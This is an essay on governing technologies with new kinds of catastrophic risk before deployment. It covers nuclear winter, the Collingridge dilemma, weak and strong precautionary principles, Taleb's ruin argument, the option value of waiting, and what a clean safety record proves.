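# Governing technologies that pose new kinds of catastrophic risk before they are deployed

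## What it means to govern a technology before it is deployed

For almost forty years after 1945, governments measured the danger of nuclear weapons chiefly by their explosive power, and from the 1950s by radioactive fallout as well. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released the energy of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb more than three thousand times as powerful. Diplomats negotiated over the weapons throughout this period. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed. Trager (2022) recounts in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that test bans and a non-proliferation regime followed, and that in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two countries already held tens of thousands of warheads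 by the early 1980s, when atmospheric scientists first proposed that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the whole planet.

To deal with that danger earlier, somebody would have had to ask, while nuclear arsenals were still small, what the fires of a large war would do to the atmosphere. Governments would also have needed a way to act on an uncertain answer. Counting megatons more carefully would not have revealed the danger, because the count did not measure effects on the climate.

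### Following the trend and getting ahead of it

Most regulation is instead trend-following, meaning that authorities set rules and tighten them in step with observed harm or the measured growth of a technology. Verma and Williams (2025) observe in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that many of the rules for nuclear power stations come from the lessons of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

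Trend-following regulation has a respectable record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on some forty years of environmental and safety rules, reports that control usually more or less kept pace with growth. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards. This approach succeeds only if the air or water does not collapse suddenly or beyond repair while the rules catch up. It also helps if people can still change whatever experience shows to be wrong. Verma and Williams point out that the builders at Fukushima settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, decades before the 2011 tsunami.

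Anticipatory governance means steering or restricting a technology based on its foreseen effects, while people can still change its course. It differs from reactive governance at each stage of a technology's life.

| Stage | Trend-following regulation | Anticipatory governance |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Funders judge scientific merit; laboratory rules reflect past laboratory accidents | Funders also ask what the result would make possible, and may attach conditions or withhold money |
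| First test | Developers find out whether the thing works; regulators study the record afterwards | Developers or outsiders work out the worst outcome beforehand, and the test waits for the answer |
| Deployment | The product goes on sale under existing law; rules tighten as injuries accumulate | Permission depends on evidence about foreseen harms |
| Spread | Limits follow the number of users or the volume of emissions | Governments control materials, designs or know-how before many people hold them |

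A society can govern a technology both before and after it is deployed. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and revise the rules after crashes.

Control is strongest at the research stage. Public agencies pay for much of the work, review the proposals and can impose conditions, and the researchers in a field are few enough to know one another. *Social Control of Technological Risks* examines three occasions on which scientists raised concerns about extreme dangers, all involving research: gene-splicing, experiments to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and new particle colliders. But this was also the stage at which experts knew least, and they could not agree whether the dangers merited serious study at all. Nothing terrible followed from the gene-splicing or the colliders, which could be due to good judgement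 or to luck.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of this difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but lack the information about its harmful effects that would justify doing so. Once they know the effects, they have less power to change it because "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

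The motor car is an example of both. An officer of the Automobile Club told a British inquiry of 1905 that dust was the chief cause of bad feeling against the car, according to an excerpt in the trade paper Commercial Motor. Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, reports that one member asked the government to keep cars capable of more than fifteen miles an hour off the public roads. John Burns, the minister responsible, declined because a Royal Commission had considered and opposed compulsory speed limiters. Another member wanted the roads tarred instead, "seeing that it is impossible to do away with motor cars entirely".

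Nobody in the exchange mentioned exhaust fumes. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace the smog of Los Angeles to them until the 1950s. By then, roads, car parks and repair shops had been built around the car. The number of motor vehicles in the United States had already risen from 8,000 in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910, according to figures from Gordon in *Putting The Car Before the Horse*. *Locked into the car* (2018), from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), attributes the car's lock-in to its mass adoption and to this infrastructure. The dilemma's two problems overlapped, rather than occurring one after the other as its simplest version suggests. A member of Parliament already thought in 1908 that the car could not be abolished, and the information problem lasted another forty years.

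In presenting the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, Winickoff (2023) weighed the expense and delay of governing late against the risk that early rules will be misguided or will needlessly hold back innovation.

To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended technologies that are easy to correct, with small units, short lead times, low fixed costs, and several options kept open, so that people discover mistakes quickly and lose little by them. This is sensible advice for power stations, but it helps much less with a danger that appears only once, at full scale, because it depends on having a second trial.

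### New risks and large risks

A qualitatively new risk works through a mechanism absent from earlier technologies, so past accident rates do not measure it. New machines do not always bring such risks. Cars raised dust, but the Automobile Club's officer noted that writers of the coaching age had already complained about dust, and the remedies were ordinary. A familiar material can also pose a new risk through a mechanism no one has recognized. Rachel Carson showed in the 1960s that certain fat-soluble chemicals build up in living things, and in the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals interfere with hormones at far lower concentrations.

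*Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes from disputes of this sort that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts trouble and delay better than a new technology does. Scientists at first disagree sincerely about the mechanism, the threatened industries add their own objections, and existing law may give nobody the authority to act. The argument rests on a reading of well-known environmental cases, not a systematic count, but it explains why regulators cope fairly well with a new engine that burns a known fuel and badly with an old refrigerant that turns out to attack the ozone layer.

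The size of a risk is separate from its novelty. American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 through a familiar kind of air pollution, more than three times the early cancer deaths projected from Chernobyl. Los Angeles smog was new in its chemistry but regional in its reach. Nuclear winter would be both new and enormous. Trend-following regulation handles this combination worst, because there are no small accidents to extrapolate from and the first full-sized one may be unbearable.

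"Enormous" here covers global catastrophes, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a world scale. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was one, killing tens of millions of people, though infectious disease was not a new kind of threat. An existential catastrophe is a global catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. Some writers use the term more broadly for any fundamental threat to civilisation, including a collapse from which people might recover. The narrower definition matters for governance because survivors can rewrite their rules after a pandemic, which is impossible after extinction.

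### From technology assessment to the OECD

Governments tried to anticipate the effects of new technologies well before anyone spoke of anticipatory governance. In the United States, the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 led to an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on what those effects were likely to be. Assessment of this kind has disappointed many who study it. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston cite policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's view that current approaches are "almost entirely reactive, ponderous and bureaucratic".

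According to Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, the phrase "anticipatory governance" hardly appears in the literature before 2001, though Alvin Toffler had written of "anticipatory democracy" in *Future Shock*. The idea took hold through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. A 2003 American law required research on the social effects of nanotechnology and regular public input into decisions about it. The National Science Foundation funded two centres for this purpose. One was at Arizona State University, which received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and David Guston's group there made anticipatory governance its guiding idea. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), including Guston, named the three parts of anticipatory governance as foresight, engagement and integration.

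Guston defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He distinguishes anticipation from prediction. In foresight exercises, researchers and others draw up several plausible futures and debate them. One such workshop was held with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease before symptoms appear, and it led the scientists to change the focus of their research. Engagement brings in the public. In 2008, for example, lay citizens in six parts of the United States deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration has social scientists work alongside the engineers.

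Critics have doubted whether nanotechnology is distinct enough to govern and whether a public that knows almost nothing about it can contribute. They have also worried that scholars who work so closely with laboratory researchers may end up sharing their overconfidence. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which is in part a reply to these critics, presents the approach as a contribution and not as a complete solution. That seems right, because a change in a laboratory's research focus is a real result but far from averting a catastrophe.

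The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) brought a broader form of the idea to governments. It has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (scanning for new technologies and assessing them), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Its stated aim is to move from managing risks to "getting ahead" of technology. The framework's policy highlights recommend foresight studies, public deliberation, supervised experiments, technical standards and codes of conduct, but no moratoriums or bans. The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) found implementation uneven across jurisdictions.

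Writers on catastrophic risk have a different emphasis. Trager also wants anticipatory rather than reactive regulation, but his priority is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because destroying them afterwards may be much harder. For lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, he favours something like the nuclear non-proliferation regime. A few states could develop the technology, and those that forgo it would receive security guarantees. The term "anticipatory governance" also appears in this literature. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* proposes a central, apolitical body in New Zealand to oversee the reduction of such risks.

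Part of the disagreement comes from the subject matter. People want different things from nanotechnology, so it makes sense to ask them. Hardly anyone wants a nuclear winter, so the open questions are whether the danger is real and who could be stopped. But people need foresight to know what to restrict. Diplomats spent decades trying to limit nuclear weapons without knowing that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter.

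### The instruments

Guston places governance between two extremes, "doing" and "banning". The mildest instrument is monitoring, in which an authority tracks who is doing what and looks for warning signs, but nobody has to change anything. Safety conditions let the work go on with precautions, such as the redundant barriers against failure in nuclear power stations. Another example is a type of lock that prevents the unauthorised arming of a warhead, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Under staged release, use widens gradually as evidence from each stage comes in, as with the successive trials of a new medicine.

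Licensing reverses the default, so nobody may proceed without permission. A moratorium stops everyone until stated conditions are met. From 2014 to 2017, for example, the United States withheld funding from some of the influenza experiments mentioned above while experts assessed the risk. A ban has no end date. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons prohibit developing and stockpiling them as well as using them, and Trager argues that the biological convention has probably done much good despite a large-scale Soviet violation.

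This order by severity is rough, since a licence that nobody can obtain is harsher than a short moratorium. Differential technological development, which delays dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones, combines several of these instruments. The precautionary principle is an attempt to settle how much evidence a government needs before it uses the severe ones. Under the principle, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay action against a serious threat.

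### Eight cases

The eight cases that follow differ in when people noticed the danger and what they did about it. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere, then went ahead. Others tried to restrict nuclear weapons before states built or spread them, and largely failed. Scientists recognized the risk of nuclear winter only after nuclear weapons had been deployed for decades. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, soon after inventing the technique. They relaxed their precautions as their fears came to look excessive. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer were already in use worldwide when governments phased them out. Nobody has yet reflected sunlight on a large scale to cool the planet, or built mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image molecules. More than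 a billion people use advanced artificial intelligence, while experts still dispute its gravest dangers.

Eight cases chosen for their variety cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They are also biased, because in every one of them somebody eventually raised the alarm, and no other choice of cases could remove that bias.

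## The arguments from precaution and irreversibility

Anyone who proposes restricting a technology before it has hurt people has to explain why the suspicion of harm is enough to justify it. The usual legal justification is the precautionary principle. The name covers rules with very different requirements, and much of the disagreement arises because critics attack the strictest rules while supporters defend the mildest.

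### Weak and strong forms

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This requirement is fairly weak, since it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, and states need only do what their capabilities allow. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, an article on heritable genetic changes, classes such rules as "negative" because they only reject full certainty as a condition for taking precautions. They do not tell a government when to act or how to weigh the costs, so a ministry that responded to a warning by funding more research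 would probably have complied.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle go much further. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, "the activities should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their possible adverse effects. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes this wording in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up another version at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents this version alongside the Rio text.

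The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is thin, as it nearly always is for a new technology, and hardly matters when the evidence is clear. Under the Rio wording, a developer may proceed despite an unproven danger unless a government chooses to step in, whereas a strong form of the precautionary principle requires the developer to stop. Medicines regulators already work roughly like the strong form, since a company may not sell a drug unless it can show adequate trials. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* describes a position between the two, in which regulators restrict an activity with uncertain but potentially serious risks until they have largely resolved the uncertainty.

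An opinion article in the South African Daily Maverick (2019) compared reversing the burden of proof to jailing people on suspicion unless they can prove their innocence. The objection is weaker than it looks, because criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution for a specific reason: they think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. By the same reasoning, the burden for a technology should fall on the side that would do more harm if it were wrong. That side will differ between a new food colouring and an organism that spreads by itself.

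### Standing in law

The weak form is better established in law. The Rio Declaration does not bind states, but treaties on climate change, biodiversity and marine pollution contain similar language. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) collects the main rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the consistent practice of states. The judges tied precaution to the duty of due diligence, and held that this duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

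Trade judges have been less receptive to the precautionary principle. In 1998, in a dispute over Europe's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006, a WTO panel said that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. WTO members may still adopt provisional food-safety measures when scientific evidence is insufficient.

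The European Union has taken the precautionary principle furthest. Its treaty names the principle only for environmental policy, but the EU's General Court extended it to health and consumer safety and held that authorities must act against potential risks. However, McLaren (2023) observes in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* that precaution is usually contested or only partly implemented, even where a jurisdiction has ratified it.

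Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it requires states to regulate artificial intelligence against the risk of extinction. Arie Trouwborst, another legal scholar whom they cite, would limit the principle to the environment. Either way, none of these rulings requires the developers of every new technology to prove it harmless. The strong form persists in particular licensing regimes and in its supporters' arguments.

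### Sunstein's objection and his narrower principle

Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". A rule against every step that might cause serious harm also forbids the alternatives, since even doing nothing might cause serious harm. Suppose a regulator refuses permission for a nuclear power station because nobody can prove it safe. The grid may then burn more coal, and people will die from the pollution, so the rule forbids both the reactor and the coal. It also forbids both strict regulation, which can itself cause deaths, and leaving people alone. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because its users neglect some of the risks, and they tend to notice those that are new and easy to picture.

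This objection seems decisive against the literal strong form of the precautionary principle. A defender could reply that only new activities carry the burden of justification. The principle could then guide decisions again, but it would treat a death from coal as less important than a death from uranium merely because coal came first. McLaren discusses a better repair, risk-risk evaluation, in which the assessor compares the dangers of an intervention with the dangers of going without it. He insists that the two scenarios match. Comparing a perfectly governed technology with a badly managed alternative would decide the result in advance.

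In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed keeping precaution but confining it to the worst harms. He argued that regulators should take special measures against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic and they cannot assign it a reliable probability. When harm would be irreversible and information is poor, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. His practical reasons for singling out these cases were that people often fail to grasp how much an enormous loss should count even when it is unlikely, and that politicians postpone precautions that cost money today and benefit somebody else decades later.

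The limits of liability law are another reason to act before deployment. The prospect of paying damages ordinarily makes a company careful, but Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that no award of damages could make a defendant bear the cost of killing millions of people or permanently altering the planet. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore unlikely to change anyone's behaviour beforehand, which leaves injunctions and regulations as the ways to prevent such harm.

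Under Sunstein's version, regulators still weigh the costs of precautions, including any new dangers they create. The European Commission also adopted this idea, called proportionality, in its guidelines of 2000. Officials should match a measure to the level of protection they have chosen, and examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Proportionality prevents the absurd results of the strong form, but it requires some estimate of the harm, which regulators lack when the mechanism is new.

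The narrower principle works best when only one of the options risks catastrophe. Some supporters of the disputed influenza experiments argued that the work would help the world prepare for a natural pandemic. If they were right, a regulator who stopped the experiments to avoid one catastrophe made another somewhat more likely. A rule to guard against the worst case does not settle which of the two to guard against, so the choice depends on the evidence for each risk.

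### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong form of the principle mathematically, on condition that people use it rarely. They distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. A gambler who has lost his last coin is ruined in this sense, because he cannot keep playing. For local harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

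Part of their argument is about repeated gambles. If each gamble has a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* independent gambles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. With their figure of one in ten thousand, the chance passes 50 per cent after roughly 7,000 gambles and reaches 99 per cent after about 46,000. Each gamble looks reasonable by itself, so a person who accepts one for that reason has no reason to refuse the next.

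"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" counts harm over all the time it lasts, so it treats permanent ruin as an infinite loss. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Experience does not help, because the evidence appears only once the ruin has happened. The paper concludes that whoever proposes an action that could cause such ruin must show with near certainty that it is safe. It exempts nuclear power from this rule because the harms are comparatively limited and well characterised, but it argues that genetically modified (GM) crops fall under the rule and should be severely limited.

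The calculation that repeated small risks eventually make catastrophe almost certain is sound, but it assumes that the risk stays roughly constant. If each gamble carried half the risk of the one before, starting at one in ten thousand, the total risk could never exceed two in ten thousand. The calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against accepting such risks habitually than against accepting one and then stopping. It matters in practice because every developer can regard its own project as the single exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends a related worry to human invention as a whole.

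Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes more trouble, because if refusing a technology also carries any chance of ruin, both options are infinitely bad and the calculation cannot rank them. This is the paralysis Sunstein described. Taleb and colleagues avoid it by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. That is sensible, but it means the decision also depends on how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for the New England sceptics' site The NESS (2014), agreed that people should have essentially no tolerance for a risk of human extinction, yet said he would accept odds of a trillion to one. He also denied that every permanent harm counts as infinite, since many permanent harms are small.

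Critics objected more strongly to applying the argument to GM crops. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argued that GM products share no property that would allow them to be judged together. Ronald Bailey argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that a ban would give up large and known benefits. Both objections could be right without refuting the general argument about ruin, because they dispute whether it applies to GM crops. In 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court relied on the precautionary principle to stop field trials of a GM aubergine. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, reported that defenders of the ruling drew on the ruin argument. The court set its decision aside the next year because the trials had already ended.

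### Tiny probabilities and plausibility thresholds

Replacing the infinite cost with a very large finite one makes comparison possible but leaves a related problem, which Johnson illustrates with a particle collider that an American government laboratory started in 2000. One risk model had put the chance of the collider creating a dangerous particle, which might eventually destroy the Earth, at no more than one in 10,000. Multiplying that upper limit by the world's population gives over 700,000 expected deaths. By contrast, American regulators of private companies often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

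The figure of one in 10,000 was an upper limit, and nobody had estimated that the danger was that likely. A second version of the laboratory's report gave a limit of one in 100,000 for the same model, which lowers the expected deaths by some 630,000 although the danger itself had not changed. With probabilities this small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may also be larger than the calculated probability.

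Multiplying a disaster's probability by its harm lets an objector block any technology by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose a technology would bring 100 units of benefit, and an objector describes a disaster that would do a trillion units of harm. Even a one-in-a-billion probability gives an expected loss of 1,000 units, ten times the benefit. If the regulator thinks the probability is lower, the objector can describe a larger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

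The usual reply is that a feared harm must meet a threshold of plausibility before the principle applies. The law-of-the-sea judges' "plausible indications" are one such threshold. *Normative Criteria and Their Inclusion in a Regulatory Framework*, an article on genome-edited plants, sets a stricter test, under which a scientific risk assessment must first identify a potential though uncertain risk, and the damage must be serious or irreversible. Read and Burnham require only a "sane possibility" of catastrophe, so their threshold depends mostly on how "sane" is interpreted.

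A threshold that requires a mechanism seems more useful than a numerical cut-off, because scientists can examine each step of a proposed mechanism, while hardly anyone can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. Even so, any threshold will miss dangers that nobody has yet described, as it would have missed nuclear winter in 1950.

### What waiting is worth

Unlike Taleb's gambler, who either bets or abstains, regulators can often postpone a decision. In the 1970s, economists worked out what postponement is worth when a choice cannot be undone. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time does not run backwards. In serious use, the word may mean that the thing lost was unique, as a species is, or that a choice has ruled out later choices. Economists made the second of these meanings precise.

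Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the central result in 1974, and Claude Henry reached it independently in the same year. They showed that comparing only the average benefits of going ahead and holding off favours irreversible projects too often, because it leaves out the value of being able to use later information. For example, the owner of a wild forest who leaves it standing can still clear it next year, but if she clears it now, anything she then learns about its value comes too late. This option value of waiting, which economists often call "quasi-option value", exists even for someone who does not dislike risk.

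Suppose that deploying a technology now brings a benefit *B* of 100 but has a probability *p* = 0.005 of causing an irreversible loss *L* of 10,000. The expected value of deploying now is *B* − *pL* = 100 − 50 = 50, so deployment would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Now suppose the regulator may wait one period while researchers look for the danger. Delay lowers the benefit of eventual deployment by *c* = 10. If the danger is real, the research reveals it with probability *q*, and it never raises a false alarm. Waiting can end in three ways:

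- With probability *pq* the danger is real and the researchers find it. The regulator forbids the technology, and the result is 0.
- With probability *p*(1 − *q*) the danger is real and the researchers miss it. Deployment brings *B* − *c* − *L*, or −9,910.
- With probability 1 − *p* there is no danger, and deployment brings *B* − *c*, or 90.

Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to (1 − *pq*)(*B* − *c*) − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, or 40 + 49.55*q* with the numbers above. Waiting is better than deploying immediately when *pq*(*L* − *B* + *c*) is greater than *c*, which here means when *q* is above about 0.20.

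| Chance that waiting reveals a real danger (*q*) | Value of waiting | Compared with deploying now (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 worse |
| 0.2 | 49.91 | almost equal |
| 0.5 | 64.78 | 14.78 better |
| 1 | 89.55 | 39.55 better |

In this table, waiting helps only through what the regulator learns. With *q* = 0, the regulator loses 10 to the delay and then takes the same gamble as before. The table also does not support a permanent ban, which is worth 0. Even if the danger were four times as likely, and deploying at once were therefore worth −100, a pause certain to reveal the danger would be worth 88.2, which is still better than never deploying.

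This is a problem when the harm can be discovered only through deployment, as in the Collingridge dilemma, because *q* is then close to zero beforehand. Parliament would have learned nothing about Los Angeles smog from a pause on motor cars in 1908, because the smog formed only once a city was full of cars. A limited trial helps if the harm grows with the scale of use. In the example, a trial at one-hundredth of full scale would add an expected loss of only 0.5 and might reveal harms that laboratory tests could not. But if one release is enough to cause the whole loss, the trial carries the full risk and would reveal the harm too late to prevent it.

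### Delays that cannot be undone

The example also assumes that delay does little harm, which may be wrong. Patients can die while regulators examine a medicine that would have saved them. If the loss from waiting were 40 instead of 10, research would need about an 80 per cent chance of exposing a real danger to justify the pause. If it were 50, no research would be good enough. Forgone benefits can be as irreversible as harms, so an analyst who counts option value only in favour of waiting will favour delay without good reason.

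A temporary halt can also become permanent. Officials expect to be blamed for allowing a disaster but seldom for preventing a benefit, and firms that profit from the restriction will defend it. In 2003 the European Union made its ban on five of the disputed cattle hormones provisional until more complete evidence was available, and the ban was still in force two decades later. In the worked example, suppose research is certain to reveal any real danger, but the pause may become a permanent ban, which has a value of zero. If the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 44 per cent, immediate deployment is the better choice. A halt that also stops research is worse still, because it prevents the learning that justified waiting.

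Time limits are the standard remedy. WTO members that adopt a provisional food-safety measure must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. Option value supports both requirements and explains why a second pause needs more justification than the first. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.5 per cent, and a first period of research with an even chance of exposing a real danger finds none. The probability then falls to about 0.25 per cent. A second pause at the same cost is worthwhile only if the new research has at least a 40 per cent chance of exposing a real danger that the first research missed, twice the chance required to justify the first pause.

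A temporary restriction may reach its closing date before anyone has learned anything. If it lapses automatically, developers can proceed even though the research was never done, which gives them a strong reason to wait for the expiry. If it continues until regulators have largely resolved the uncertainty, as in Applegate's formulation, its opponents may never be able to end it. Automatic expiry is probably the safer default when the harm would be recoverable, but when the harm could end in ruin, it makes more sense to keep the restriction, fund the research and require officials to defend each renewal in public.

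## The argument that past experience does not cover new kinds of risk

The case for waiting depends on how likely the danger is, and history is the obvious source for a regulator's estimate. People have introduced a great many technologies since the industrial revolution, while most of the world has grown richer and healthier and civilisation has survived. This record can make it seem that the next invention will probably be fine too.

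Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, accept this record but deny that it covers the risks they worry about. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefits of new technologies have so far far outweighed the harms.
2. In the period behind that judgement, no technology caused a global catastrophe.
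3. Some coming technologies might cause one. Past accident rates cannot give the probability of a harm without precedent, and people cannot learn to manage it by trial and error if the first error is a catastrophe.
4. Governments must therefore investigate such risks and prepare for them while the evidence is still speculative.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a companion policy brief by Beckstead, Ord, Bostrom and four others, makes the point about accident rates most clearly.

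The evidence for the benefits is strong. Over 150 years, average real income in Britain rose more than sevenfold, and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. These gains already reflect the harm from the period's industrial accidents and pollution, so there is no need to subtract it again.

Whether technology has ever caused a global catastrophe depends on whose history one counts. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) points out that the inventions that carried European power across the oceans were ruinous for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Nobody survives extinction to record it, so anyone who looks back will find that it has not happened, however high the risk has been. The record also leaves out near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, when the odds of nuclear war were, by President Kennedy's later estimate, "somewhere between one out of three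 and even".

Beckstead and Ord conclude that governments should include these dangers in foresight programmes and risk assessments, and take "all reasonable steps" against the scientifically plausible ones. They do not ask for any bans. Someone who wants to restrict a particular technology still has to show that the restriction would do more good than harm.

### What a good record proves

Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance a clean record gives. Suppose each of *n* independent cases has the same unknown probability *p* of causing harm. The chance that none causes harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *p* compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is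 approximately 3/*n*. Drug companies use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect has not appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Harmless cases (*n*) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A record of a thousand harmless technologies is compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as 0.3 per cent per technology, though the true rate could be zero. If each of the next hundred technologies did carry a 0.3 per cent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 26 per cent. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would require three million harmless cases.

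A record of survival is reassuring only if it is very long. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out each century, they would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting this long, so Beckstead and Ord infer that the natural risk is probably lower. They derive a limit of 1 in 5,000 per century from the 1.8 million years that *Homo erectus* survived. (They also put the chance of surviving that long at that risk below 2 per cent, but it is about 2.7 per cent.) The world has gone only 81 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war. If we treat each year as a separate case, that record excludes only annual risks above about 3.6 per cent. At that rate, another nuclear attack within a century would be almost certain.

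The bound also holds only if somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, a trial looked for side effects. Asbestos and leaded petrol, for example, would have counted as harmless for years.

Most importantly, past cases bound the risk of the next one only if it belongs to the same population. A drug trial in adults sets no bound on the risk to newborns. Likewise, centuries of natural epidemics don't bound the risk from engineered pathogens. A natural pathogen that is too deadly and too contagious runs out of hosts, but genetic engineers can get around that limit. In 2001, Australian researchers modified mousepox, a virus that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even among mice immune to the original.

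Experts can wrongly assume that a new case belongs to a class they know. Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff, said that the atomic bomb "will never go off" and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that Leahy was technically knowledgeable and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But his experience was with chemical explosives, which did not show whether a nuclear bomb would work.

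### How a trend can break

A discontinuity is a break after which the earlier trend no longer predicts a technology's power or harm. It can be a jump in power, a threshold in effects or a change in who can cause harm. Each kind calls for different precautions.

Explosives are the standard example of a jump in power. The Future of Humanity Institute says the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and that hydrogen bombs multiplied this by another thousand. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. By the same measure, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the earlier pace, that step would have taken some seven thousand years, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons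 on historic trends in explosives*. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* notes that no other source of energy lies between them.

The size of a technological jump depends on how it is measured. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton. Anyone who tracked only the cost of explosive power would have seen no breakthrough in 1945. To foresee a jump in power, somebody has to calculate from the underlying science what the first full-scale device could do.

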